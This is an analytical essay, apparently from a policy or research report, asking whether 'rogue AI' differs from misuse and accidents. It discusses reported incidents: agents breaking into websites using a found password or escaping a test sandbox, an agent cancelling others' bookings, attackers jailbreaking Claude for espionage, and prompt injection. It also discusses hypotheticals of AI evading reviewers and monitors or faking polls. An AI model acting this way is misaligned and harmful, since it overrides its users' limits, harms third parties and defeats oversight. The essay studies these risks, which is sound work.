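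Other specialists have criticized the same safeguards. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, told Ramesh (2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*) that OpenAI had relied on an assessment it made at the start of the test. An agent can gain new capabilities during a long-running task, which can create new risks, and he thinks the developer should reconsider whether to continue the task each time this happens. In Leveson's terms, the people in charge were using an outdated process model. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* mentions media reports that somebody had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to incidents of this kind. If the reports are accurate, this kind of intrusion was foreseeable, and OpenAI can't call it an accident in the legal sense.

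Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* that people who speak of "rogue" AI are confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function, the part of training that scores a system's behaviour. The agents were working on a task that OpenAI had set, with access that OpenAI had given them. Fortune similarly objects to the words "escape" and "hallucinate", which make a product's faults sound like a person's actions.

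Nguyen and her co-authors also draw on *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), in which Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal's email lures the reader to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline. Only the page is malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The better defences are outside the model, such as software that scans incoming mail and blocks known malicious addresses.

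*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of recorded incidents by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives this view some support. It warns that measures aimed only at models could miss failures of human oversight and harms that arise when an organisation integrates AI into its work. It also found only a weak correlation between a model's capabilities and the risk of harm. Many of the incidents involved single-purpose systems, though, so this finding may not hold for agents that can choose how to pursue a goal.

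The two arguments are harder to reconcile on responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor think that companies like the idea of safety as a property of models because it would make liability simple, with a developer liable only if its guarantee failed. Without that idea, they say, responsibility for misuse becomes "extremely messy", since the developer, the user and the operators of other services might all have prevented the harm. Nguyen and her co-authors can assign responsibility much more clearly because OpenAI built the models, ran the tests and set the safeguards itself. If a customer had been running the agents on another company's servers, it would be harder to say whose safeguard had failed.

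In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. He thinks blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful.

### Why the agent looked for a way round

The safeguards account convincingly explains why the Hugging Face intrusion became serious. The same agents would have done far less damage behind a better barrier, or under staff who stopped the test at the first alert. Investigators can also check this account, since a company keeps records of alerts and decisions. But it doesn't explain why the agents were looking for a way past the barrier.

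Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is of limited help here, because it depends on the model lacking context. The model that writes a phishing email can't see the malicious page, but the rent agent saw the login page and the old document where it found the password, so it had most of the information a person would need to realise that it shouldn't log in. Narayanan and Kapoor also say their essay is mainly about misuse, and that its argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and reward hacking.

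In September 2026, a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly explained why this gap matters by distinguishing two kinds of failure, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A system that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request will usually improve as it becomes more competent. If a system pursues a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions, greater competence can make the problem worse, because the system gets better at reaching that goal. The panel put the Hugging Face agents in the second group. It also found that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the response had all failed, so it agrees with Nguyen and her co-authors about the safeguards but disagrees about what else investigators should study.

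The heavy machinery comparison fails at the same point. A factory press doesn't search for gaps in its guard, so the guard stays adequate if somebody maintains it. A barrier around an AI agent can become inadequate without anyone loosening it, because the next model is better at finding weaknesses. A safety engineer could include this in a STAMP analysis as a change in the controlled system, but would need to know how persistently the next model is likely to try to get past the barrier, which depends on how its developer trained it.

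Two articles partly explain why the agents searched. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some of their tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, and that the agents then tried other ways to satisfy the evaluation, including interfering with the scoring. In DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff says that developers train current models to find the most effective path to a solution. The same writer criticises OpenAI for responding inadequately to three alarms, and evidently sees no conflict between blaming the company and asking what its training produced.

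Marius Hobbhahn, who studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, told Scientific American that similar behaviour is appearing in several developers' systems, even though the developers have multibillion-dollar incentives to eliminate it. This suggests that the cause is not just one company's carelessness. Hobbhahn takes the pattern as a sign that the problem is hard to fix, but accepts that the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable. A defender of the accident view could answer that the companies train their models in similar ways and under similar commercial pressure, so human decisions may still be the common cause.

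That answer is reasonable, and Khlaaf's point about faulty reward functions leads to the same conclusion, since people design the rewards. But it requires investigators to ask why the model behaved as it did, and Nguyen and her co-authors fear that this question will help the company's lawyers. They are right that a company can use it to delay or confuse an inquiry. However, investigators who don't ask it can leave the underlying problem unfixed. The council can delete the document containing the password, and the firm can block that one website, but an agent trained to finish the job by any means will still look for a way in when it reaches the next council's login page.

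## Is a rogue AI a case of misuse?

The rent agent's break-in wasn't misuse in the narrower sense, because nobody wanted the harm. In many real incidents somebody does want harm, but these people differ greatly in how closely they direct the agent that causes it, and some of their agents do things they never asked for.

### An attack that people directed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which people stayed in charge. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsors it. The company confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

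An operator began each attack by entering a target. The group's software split the work into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The copies mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and reported to the operator, who decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, they collected passwords, worked out what each one gave access to, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

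Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this figure on the volume and pattern of requests, and it could see only what the group did with Claude. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract a database, and the operator took five to twenty minutes to approve what to steal.

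Even if the estimate is right, the share of the work an agent did doesn't show whether it was rogue. A landowner who hires a demolition crew does almost none of the demolition, but he still decides that it will happen. GTG-1002's operators chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attack, when to use stolen passwords to get further into a network, and what data to take.

The operators didn't approve every step. In the database example, Claude created a hidden account for getting back in later, and the operator reviewed the work only afterwards. But the operator had told Claude to work independently on an intrusion, and a hidden account is an ordinary part of an intrusion. The operator had therefore authorised steps of that kind, much as a sales manager authorises phone calls she never hears. Since the operators authorised both the goals and the methods, the agents were autonomous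 but not rogue.

Anthropic hadn't authorised any of this. The company trains Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, and the operators got round this training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. But a developer's disapproval isn't enough to make an agent rogue. If it were, the term would cover every chatbot that a user had tricked into helping with a crime, and few cases would be left to call misuse.

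Claude did depart from the operators' wishes in one way, which was that it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For instance, it reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. These inventions hindered the attack, so they were probably errors rather than steps Claude chose in pursuit of a goal.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that large-scale misuse requires an AI system that is reasonably well aligned with its operators, because they can't use it to carry out a plan if they can't get it to do what they want. On this view, misuse and rogue AI are close to opposites. The paper is about future systems that surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, and it concludes that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

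The espionage campaign mostly supports the argument, but it also shows that operators don't need an agent that would accept their real aim if they can deceive it about that aim, as they did with Claude. A more capable system might be harder to fool, and operators would then need the closer alignment that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have in mind.

### A harmful goal and little supervision

Some people give an AI agent a harmful goal and let it act on its own. In 2023, about a month after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, an anonymous user built ChaosGPT from AutoGPT, a program that adds memory and internet access to a chatbot. The user described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. ChaosGPT searched Google for weapons of mass destruction, saved the results and tweeted to try to influence people.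 It achieved nothing more because, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, it couldn't make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

The *Overview* uses ChaosGPT to show that malicious people could create rogue AIs on purpose. This fits the paper's definition, under which a rogue AI pursues goals against our interests. But if "rogue" means acting without authorisation, ChaosGPT wasn't rogue, because its user had asked for everything it tried to do.

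It may not have been misuse either. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites the case as one that blurs the boundary between accidents and malicious use, and acknowledges that the user may have been joking. If so, nobody wanted humanity destroyed, and if a more capable version had hurt somebody, the harm would have been an accident, though a foreseeable one for which the user deserved blame. The instructions and the agent's behaviour would be the same whether or not the user was joking, so the agent's records alone might not show whether there had been misuse.

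Attackers now build such agents in earnest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an agent designed to carry out up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval. Its instructions listed about 74 tools for finding targets, stealing passwords and databases, and controlling networks of infected machines. The security company Symantec captured these instructions with a decoy AI service. The decoy didn't run the attackers' tools, so we know what the agent was for but not how well it worked. Unlike GTG-1002's operators, the people running this agent would not have approved individual attacks, but any theft it committed would still have been misuse, because its makers built it to steal.

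An agent may also go beyond the harmful goal it received. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) reports a case observed by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. After a model failed to exploit a particular vulnerability, it judged the target to be of little value and looked for a better one, although no one had asked it to switch.

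Whether this was rogue behaviour depends on the attacker's orders. The agent was following them if he had asked for any vulnerable machine, but not if he had named a single company, even if he was delighted with the new target. Attackers won't always like such a change. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio imagines a military AI system that is ordered to destroy an enemy's computer infrastructure and comes to treat the enemy's people as obstacles to that goal. Its commanders' wish to damage computers explains why the system was attacking the enemy at all, but not why it attacked people.

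In other cases, the person who wants the harm is an outsider. According to Il Foglio, in May 2026 an attacker stole about $175,000 by targeting Bankr, an assistant that manages a digital wallet and carries out transactions on command. The attacker sent the wallet a digital token that unlocked extra permissions. A related method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database that the agent will read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such attacks as particularly hard to defend against, because neither the user nor the developer controls the material containing the instructions.

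These thefts are misuse by the outsider, but a hijacked agent can also be rogue. If it planned its own way through its owner's network to steal files for an attacker, it would be pursuing a goal that neither its owner nor its developer had authorised. Both labels would then be correct, but "misuse" would be more useful to an engineer trying to prevent another theft, because the agent's weakness was that it couldn't distinguish its owner's instructions from an intruder's.

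### Bengio's routes to a rogue AI

Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. The definition covers systems whether or not their actions are authorised, so it includes one that kills people on its owner's orders. He thinks the fastest route to such a system is for a "genocidal" person to build one deliberately. Once the method for building AI systems smarter than people is public, one person with the skills and equipment could do this. A nuclear bomb, by comparison, requires enormous capital and expertise, and destroys only a city or region.

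Bengio's other routes don't require anybody to intend harm. A system with a harmless goal may adopt a harmful subgoal. For example, if people ask it to fix climate change, it might design a virus that kills much of the population, because human activity is the main obstacle. A system might also find a way to give itself the reward it received in training, and then put keeping that reward ahead of people's instructions. Researchers fascinated by human-like machines might give one a survival instinct. Finally, competition between companies and between armies could favour increasingly autonomous systems, until one of them puts its own survival first.

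*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also describes people whose motives are harder to classify. Some operators may release a self-preserving system because they underestimate the danger or think the likely profit is worth it. Some people would be happy to see AI replace humanity, and might give a system the goal of preserving itself for that reason. Others might do the same with good intentions, because they want to interact with something more like a person.

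Misuse clearly covers the genocidal builder. It arguably also covers those who want humanity replaced, although they would deny that the result is a harm. It doesn't cover the profit-seeker or the person who wants company, even though they might release the same system. The difference matters for prevention. Bengio points out that knowing how to build safe superintelligent systems won't stop somebody from building a dangerous one. Against the genocidal builder he therefore proposes social measures, such as better mental health care and less inequality, so that fewer people turn to violence.

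A figure in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also separates losses of control that people intend from those they don't. It divides them with two questions. Does the AI system actively undermine human control? If it does, did somebody design or instruct it to? The answers give three kinds:

- passive loss of control, which comes from over-reliance;
- active and intentional, in which the system undermines control because somebody wanted it to;
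- active and unintentional, in which it undermines control although nobody wanted that.

Researchers have paid most attention to active, unintentional loss of control. Uuk and colleagues, who study this kind, note that "unintentional" refers to people's intentions, not the AI's. If an agent carefully planned to avoid shutdown and nobody had asked it to, the case would therefore count as unintentional.

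The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 gives an example of intentional loss of control in which a person tells a capable system to resist interference and ignore later requests. If he then orders it to stop and it refuses, it is obeying his first instruction. It would be odd to call this system rogue, at least towards him, though everyone else would have lost control of it too.

Intentional loss of control isn't always misuse, because some motives for it aren't malicious. The 2025 edition gives the wish to protect a system from interference as one such motive, and the 2026 edition adds that some people may try to remove restrictions for ethical reasons as emotional attachments to AI systems grow stronger. Someone who frees a system out of affection intends the loss of control but doesn't want anyone hurt. Both editions say that nobody knows how common such motives are, and the 2025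 edition found little work on safeguards against people who have them.

Misuse also doesn't require a loss of control. GTG-1002's operators could presumably have called off their attacks at any time.

### Whose values did the outcome serve?

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, doubts that we can always sort disasters by who wanted them. She starts from common definitions, under which a bad outcome is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators didn't, and an accident if those in power didn't want it and it happened through error.

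In her example, Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His business will thrive if he buys it and struggle if he doesn't. He suspects that if people keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as business leaders who expect climate change to be a catastrophe still buy petrol vehicles for their companies. Eventually the systems use all the resources in the universe to keep many 21st-century businesses nominally successful.

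The outcome satisfied the AI systems' strange values, which suggests misalignment. But it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which sounds like misuse. Legislators or the technology's makers may also have been wrong to leave the decision to Bob, so from their side it looks like an accident. Grace concludes that the outcome needed both a misuser and a misaligned AI, and that it makes little sense to trace it to one party's values. She considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

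If misuse requires wanting the harm, Bob isn't a misuser. He wanted a thriving business and would have been just as happy with a system that didn't take over. His case is closer to structural risk, since the systems would have taken over even if he had refused to buy one. But Grace is right that calling the outcome misalignment would leave out half the explanation, because the misaligned systems gained their power from customers who could see the takeover coming.

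A much smaller case has the same mixture. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) describes how Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian company, used an agent to book classes that filled up quickly. When he was fourth on a waiting list, he asked the agent whether he could move higher. It tested whether it could cancel other people's reservations, and in doing so removed the person at the top of the list. Bird told it to reverse this, but it couldn't.

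Moving up a waiting list means someone else moves down, so Bird's question did involve a small gain at other people's expense, and the result served his interests. But he hadn't asked the agent to remove anyone, and he tried to undo the damage. Bird therefore didn't misuse the agent, which went rogue in how it pursued his goal.

### Can a developer misuse its own agent?

Developers usually know more about the dangers than customers like Bob or Bird. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI loosened its safeguards to measure its models' hacking abilities (*Did OpenAI's AI agents go 'rogue'?*, The Indian Express, 2026). But no person ordered the attack, according to *AI agents are going rogue* (Tom's Guide, 2026).

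In *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Richard Werner, a consultant at the security company Trend Micro, objects to the excuse that the AI acted on its own. He argues that building an autonomous system, testing it with fewer constraints and failing to contain it are all decisions by the organisation, which is accountable for each of them. He adds that nobody would accept the same excuse from a bank whose fraud software froze every customer's account.

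There is a case for calling this misuse, though Werner doesn't. In ordinary English, a person who stands a ladder on a wet table is misusing the ladder, even though he doesn't want to fall. The word would also draw attention to the company's decisions, as critics of the phrase "rogue AI" want.

Too much else would then count as misuse. A haulage company knows that some of its lorries will crash, but we don't say it misuses them. We might say so if it sent them out with bad brakes, but then "misuse" would mean little more than "blameworthy use", and we would need another word for what GTG-1002 did. We can hold a developer responsible without calling the harm misuse, because "negligence" and "recklessness" already describe causing harm without wanting to.

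The remedies also differ. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic banned the group's accounts, warned the victims, told the authorities and improved its methods for detecting attacks. These measures work against a hostile customer, but they would help little with a developer that runs a careless test on its own computers, where there is no account to ban. Such a test needs better containment and someone with the authority to stop it.

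Some engineers also use "misuse" for cases where the agent is the misuser. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) uses "capability misuse" for an agent that uses a legitimate power in a way its task doesn't justify. The paper's example is an agent that is assigned to free up storage space and deletes a live database to do it. If the agent had given up on the storage problem and adopted destruction as its new goal, that would be "task drift" instead. The rent agent would count as a case of capability misuse. The distinction helps engineers, but a reader who saw only the word "misuse" in an incident report wouldn't know whether to look for a criminal, a careless company or a badly trained model.

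A developer can still misuse its agent in the narrow sense. One test is whether the people responsible would have thought their plan had failed if the agent had done its work without harming anyone. GTG-1002's operators would have, since their aim was to steal secrets. OpenAI would have been relieved if its test had ended without an intrusion. But a company that sold data-gathering agents because they break into password-protected sites would be misusing them, since it would want the break-ins as a means to profit. The agents wouldn't be rogue, because the company would have authorised what they do.

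### What misuse covers

| How a person is involved | Is it misuse? | Is the agent rogue? |
|---|---|---|
| Directs the agent's attack | Yes | No, while it keeps to the attack |
| Sets a destructive goal and leaves the agent to it | Yes, if the person means it | No, while it keeps to the goal and to means the person would allow |
| Sets a harmful goal, which the agent exceeds | Yes, for the harm the person wanted | Yes, for whatever falls outside the orders |
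| Hijacks somebody else's agent | Yes, by the hijacker | Yes, if it chooses its own steps towards the hijacker's goal |
| Runs an unsafe agent but wants no harm | No | Yes, if it goes beyond what the developer and user authorised |

Misuse can't cover the cases in the last row, which include some of the incidents that made "rogue AI" a common phrase. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* describes one that closely resembles the rent case. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on healthcare was blocked while looking for information, and broke into an Australian government website that holds Medicare statistics. Better checks on customers might have stopped GTG-1002, but they can't prevent a break-in that no customer wants. If investigators called this incident misuse, they would look for a culprit with a motive, when they need to find out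 why an agent with an ordinary research task didn't stop when it was blocked.

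## What could make rogue AI a category of its own?

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind group AI risks that developers can address with similar measures, which gives four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Grouping them this way is the most direct way to find out whether rogue AI needs separate treatment.

Structural risks are those with no single person or system at fault. An investigator can classify any other harm that the developer didn't intend by first asking whether the user wanted it. If so, it was misuse. If the user didn't want it, the harm was misalignment when the AI system caused it knowingly and a mistake otherwise.

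Each kind of risk calls for different measures. Against misuse, developers vet their users, protect their models from theft and train them to refuse harmful requests. Against misalignment, they improve their supervision of training, then limit the finished system's access and monitor it closely, as they would an insider they don't trust. Mistakes call for ordinary safety engineering, such as checking each action before it takes effect or introducing the system in stages. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't supply.

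Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" without reference to awareness. In their sense, an AI system knows about a harm if the harm has an "intrinsic reason", a factor that the system could in principle predict and that must therefore be present in the system or its training. It is enough that researchers could detect the factor in the system's internal activity, even if the system can't put it into words. An "extrinsic reason" lies in the outside world. For example, if a chatbot jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral it hasn't been told about, the joke is a mistake.

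The rent agent's task was to collect public figures, and it had read the login page, so its break-in was misalignment. The agent that deleted a live database made a mistake if nothing it had read showed that the database was live. If it had read a label marking the database as live and deleted the data anyway, that would have been misalignment too.

This doesn't quite give rogue AI a category of its own, because misalignment in this sense covers much more. It includes a system that rejects loan applications from minority groups too often, and a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user thinks. Neither pursues a goal through a series of chosen steps. Shah and colleagues also say that their four areas are not a categorisation, because they overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself, and developers would then need measures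 against both misalignment and misuse. Shah and colleagues designed the division for harm severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, not for an intrusion into one council's website.

### The argument in six steps

The case for a separate category combines points from several writers:

1. A kind of risk deserves its own category if its members share causes and remedies that other risks lack.
2. A rogue agent adapts to safeguards, and faulty equipment does not.
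3. Nobody can deter, arrest or bargain with a rogue agent as they can with a human criminal.
4. Many copies of a rogue agent can fail in the same way at once.
5. A rogue agent's aim may be one that nobody gave it.
6. Rogue AI therefore differs from both accidents and misuse in its causes and remedies, and deserves its own category.

Doctors use the standard in step 1 when they give separate names to two infections that cause the same fever, because antibiotics cure only one of them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* applies a similar standard when it separates systems that succeed at something people don't want from systems that fail at something people do want. It recommends testing the capabilities of the first kind and making the second kind more trustworthy. The reason to keep two risks apart is even stronger if the remedy for one makes the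 other worse, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think can happen with misalignment and misuse.

The clearest difference between a rogue agent and faulty equipment is that the agent can adapt to being checked, whereas a worn brake fails whether or not an inspector is watching. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that writes software and is rewarded for each change that developers adopt. It learns to aim for accepted changes instead of good code. At first it takes shortcuts only where reviewers are unlikely to notice. When the developers come to trust it and relax their checks, it submits a change with a hidden weakness that lets it release later changes without review.

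This affects the remedy. Replacing worn brakes makes a car safer, but training a model until its monitor stops raising alarms may teach it to hide the behaviour that set them off. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to keep the monitor out of training. They also think that defences built to withstand an adversary should be enough to prevent harm from mistakes. But a barrier that stops an agent from entering the wrong database by mistake may not stop one that is trying to get in.

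Burglars adapt too, so adaptation alone would put rogue agents in the same category as criminals. The difference is deterrence. Societies prevent deliberate harm partly by stopping it, as when police intercept an attack, and partly by deterring it with the threat of prison. That threat has no obvious equivalent for a rogue agent. Threatening to switch off an agent that plans ahead might influence it, but might also give it a reason to avoid being switched off. Bargaining is no easier. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters a language model's beliefs, so an agreement reached in one session may have little effect in the next.

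Sceptics answer that the law can deter the company that built the agent. That is true, and a good reason to keep liability, but fear of a fine affects the agent only if it leads the company to change the agent or its surroundings. Developers can also do things to an agent that no court can do to a suspect, such as putting it through the same situation a thousand times, examining its internal activity and retraining it. Rogue agents may therefore be easier to deal with than criminals in some respects, but they still require different remedies.

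The point about copies adds less. Copies of one model have had the same training, so a situation that leads one to hunt for a password will probably lead many to do so, whereas a hundred clerks would react in different ways. But a manufacturer that fits the same bad brake to a hundred thousand cars has the same problem. Misuse may also reach this scale. Shah and colleagues note that one person can use a car as a weapon today and might be able to use a fleet in future. Copying makes the harm larger but doesn't set rogue AI apart, so the argument is better without step 4.

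Step 5, about aims that nobody gave, is much stronger. Shah and colleagues describe two ways such aims arise. In specification gaming, the designers reward the wrong thing, as with the system rewarded for accepted changes. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns an unintended goal that fits the training examples just as well as the intended one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an example from CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to avoid obstacles and collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and carried on to the end as skilfully as before.

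Nobody had told the agent to reach the end of the level, and no part of it had broken. When researchers trained an agent on levels with coins in many places, it went for the coin wherever it was. The usual remedies for accidents and misuse, such as a guard rail or a check on customers, would not have changed the original agent's goal. But reaching the end of a video game level is a very modest aim. When Shah and colleagues wrote in April 2025, nobody had yet observed goal misgeneralisation producing a long-term goal, and they were more uncertain about this step than about any other on the path to a deceptive AI system.

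They propose a remedy for this kind of cause, called informed oversight. The overseers try to learn everything the system "knew" when it produced an output, and approve the output only if they would still endorse it. They might ask the system for the side effects of its plan, and check its internal activity in case the answer is dishonest. Informed oversight wouldn't help against a mistake, because the system itself lacks the relevant knowledge. It wouldn't help much against GTG-1002 either, because the people running that espionage campaign would have endorsed the thefts. Nobody yet knows whether informed oversight will work on very capable systems.

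### The objection that software has no intent

Much of this argument describes agents in words normally used for people, such as "aim" and "know", and many writers object that software has no intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency that people attribute to them. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) cautions that because developers train language models to mimic people, text that reads like the pursuit of a goal is poor evidence that the model has one.

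The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a way to talk about a machine's goals without settling what the machine is really like. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers how somebody playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. The player could use the laws of physics to trace the electrical activity through the machine, which Dennett called the physical stance, or follow the program's instructions and assume that everything works as designed, which he called the design stance. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for either method. The player's best hope was to take what Dennett called the intentional stance and work out the most rational move, given the aim of winning and the information the computer had.

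He claimed that people can predict the computer's moves by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and that the predictions are the same whatever we call the things we ascribe. He didn't claim that the computer really had beliefs and desires, and his argument didn't depend on whether it was conscious or belonged to the community of moral agents.

Dennett added that people generally reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in. This gives us a practical way to tell a rogue act from a fault, which is to ask what we would need to know to predict it. A mechanic needs to know the condition of the brake pads to predict that a brake will fail, but for predicting the break-in at the council, it would be more useful to know that the agent was trying to complete a table and had reached a login page. An investigator can also switch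 stances without contradiction, explaining the agent's search for a password by its goal and then taking the design stance to ask why the company built and tested it as it did. Talking about an agent's goals therefore doesn't have to excuse the company.

One difficulty is that the intentional stance seems to fit almost anything. We could say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 65 degrees and believes that closing a switch will warm it. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, answers with what he calls the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. The goal of finding food shows what these behaviours have in common, which a description of the animal's nerves and muscles is unlikely to do. A thermostat's behaviour has no such variety for a goal to explain. The rent agent is more like the animal, because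 it searched the web, read an old document and filled in a login form, and these steps have in common that they led to the figures.

Language models are harder to predict in this way than animals or people. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so an apparent goal may disappear when the wording changes. Researchers have also lacked a systematic way to test whether ascribing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do in new circumstances, according to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), which offers a framework for such tests.

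Some philosophers think successful prediction isn't enough to show that a system has beliefs and desires. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* contrasts Dennett's view with that of Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs and desires are real representations inside a system that cause it to act. An engineer designing a barrier can leave this question open, because she needs to know only what the agent is likely to try. The question matters more to a researcher who hopes to find an unwanted goal inside a model and remove it.

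### A definition of intention

Ward and colleagues define intention precisely enough for the definition to apply to software. In their simplest example, Alice waters her plants. She intends to make them grow, because she would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. More generally, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome.

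We can write the condition as a comparison of expected scores:

score of the action taken ≤ score of an alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

Suppose the rent agent scores 10 for a complete table and loses 1 for the work of finding and using a password (the numbers are invented). Breaking in then scores 9, while leaving the password alone scores 0 because the agent gets no table. The next table shows the new score for leaving the password alone when each outcome is guaranteed in turn.

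| Outcome that happens anyway | Score for leaving the password alone | Is it at least 9? | Did the agent intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent obtains the council's figures | 10 | Yes | Yes, as its goal |
| The agent gets past the login page | 10, because it can then copy the figures | Yes | Yes, as a means |
| The council takes its website down for two days | 0 | No | No, it was a side effect |

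An agent may also act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, so Ward and colleagues let an investigator guarantee several outcomes together, provided that none is superfluous. Without this condition, we could guarantee both the figures and the loss of the website, get a score of 10, and wrongly conclude that the agent had intended to bring the website down.

So the agent intended the unauthorised access but not the damage to the council. The damage would still have been unintended if the agent had foreseen it. In another of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Shah and colleagues' word "knowingly" covers such foreseen side effects, so their misalignment category is also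 broader than intended harm.

Investigators usually can't see an agent's scores, but they can bring about an outcome themselves and watch whether the agent changes its behaviour. In an informal test, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user said "apple". In a version where the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then changed its approach.

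Another trial shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. It refused when the researchers added a line in which the user claimed to already know how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues think it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the new line named C-4, or that the name may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. They acknowledge that their definition assumes a system that adapts reliably to changes, and that it is unclear how far language models do.

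### What the argument needs

The argument for a separate category depends on agents being able to plan, at least in the sense that they choose steps because those steps lead towards a goal, and try others when blocked. A rogue agent that couldn't do this wouldn't adapt to safeguards, and would be no different from faulty equipment. Whether current agents do this knowingly has to be settled by experiment.

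The argument doesn't depend on consciousness, guilt or a wish to hurt anyone, or on the kind of intention that philosophers of language discuss. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a language model's words have no meaning of their own because the model can't intend to refer to or communicate anything. Even if this is right, a system can get into an account by typing the password without meaning anything by it.

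A more serious challenge is that an AI system may have no single goal. Its behaviour may come from many competing habits learned in training, each of which applies only in certain situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that such a system could still learn to plan, because planning is a flexible way to solve problems. They add that even habits can be dangerous, since training keeps the ones that help to achieve goals, and these may include acquiring resources or power. The first reply fits the argument for a separate category better, because an agent that acted purely from habit might do great harm but would be less likely to find a way round a new barrier.

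### Forbidden means and unauthorised ends

Another objection is that the category has no clear boundary. An agent may use forbidden means to reach a goal that somebody gave it, as the rent agent did, or it may pursue a goal that nobody gave it, as the CoinRun agent did. Shah and colleagues imagine an example of each. A trading system is rewarded for making money and loses reward when its trainers catch it trading on inside information, so it learns to do so without getting caught. An AI system that helps to plan a city becomes committed to a layout it considers best. It fakes opinion polls and hides complaints to get the plan adopted, although it knows that most people wouldn't like the result.

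There are good reasons to reserve "rogue" for agents with ends of their own. If an agent breaks in only to finish a task, its reason for breaking in disappears when somebody supplies the figures or cancels the task. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* cites a standard account on which an agent should pursue a goal until it is achieved or proves impossible, and then drop it. By that standard, the rent agent's main fault was that it didn't treat the task as impossible when the only way to finish it was to break in. That fault looks easier to correct than a settled wish to rebuild a city.

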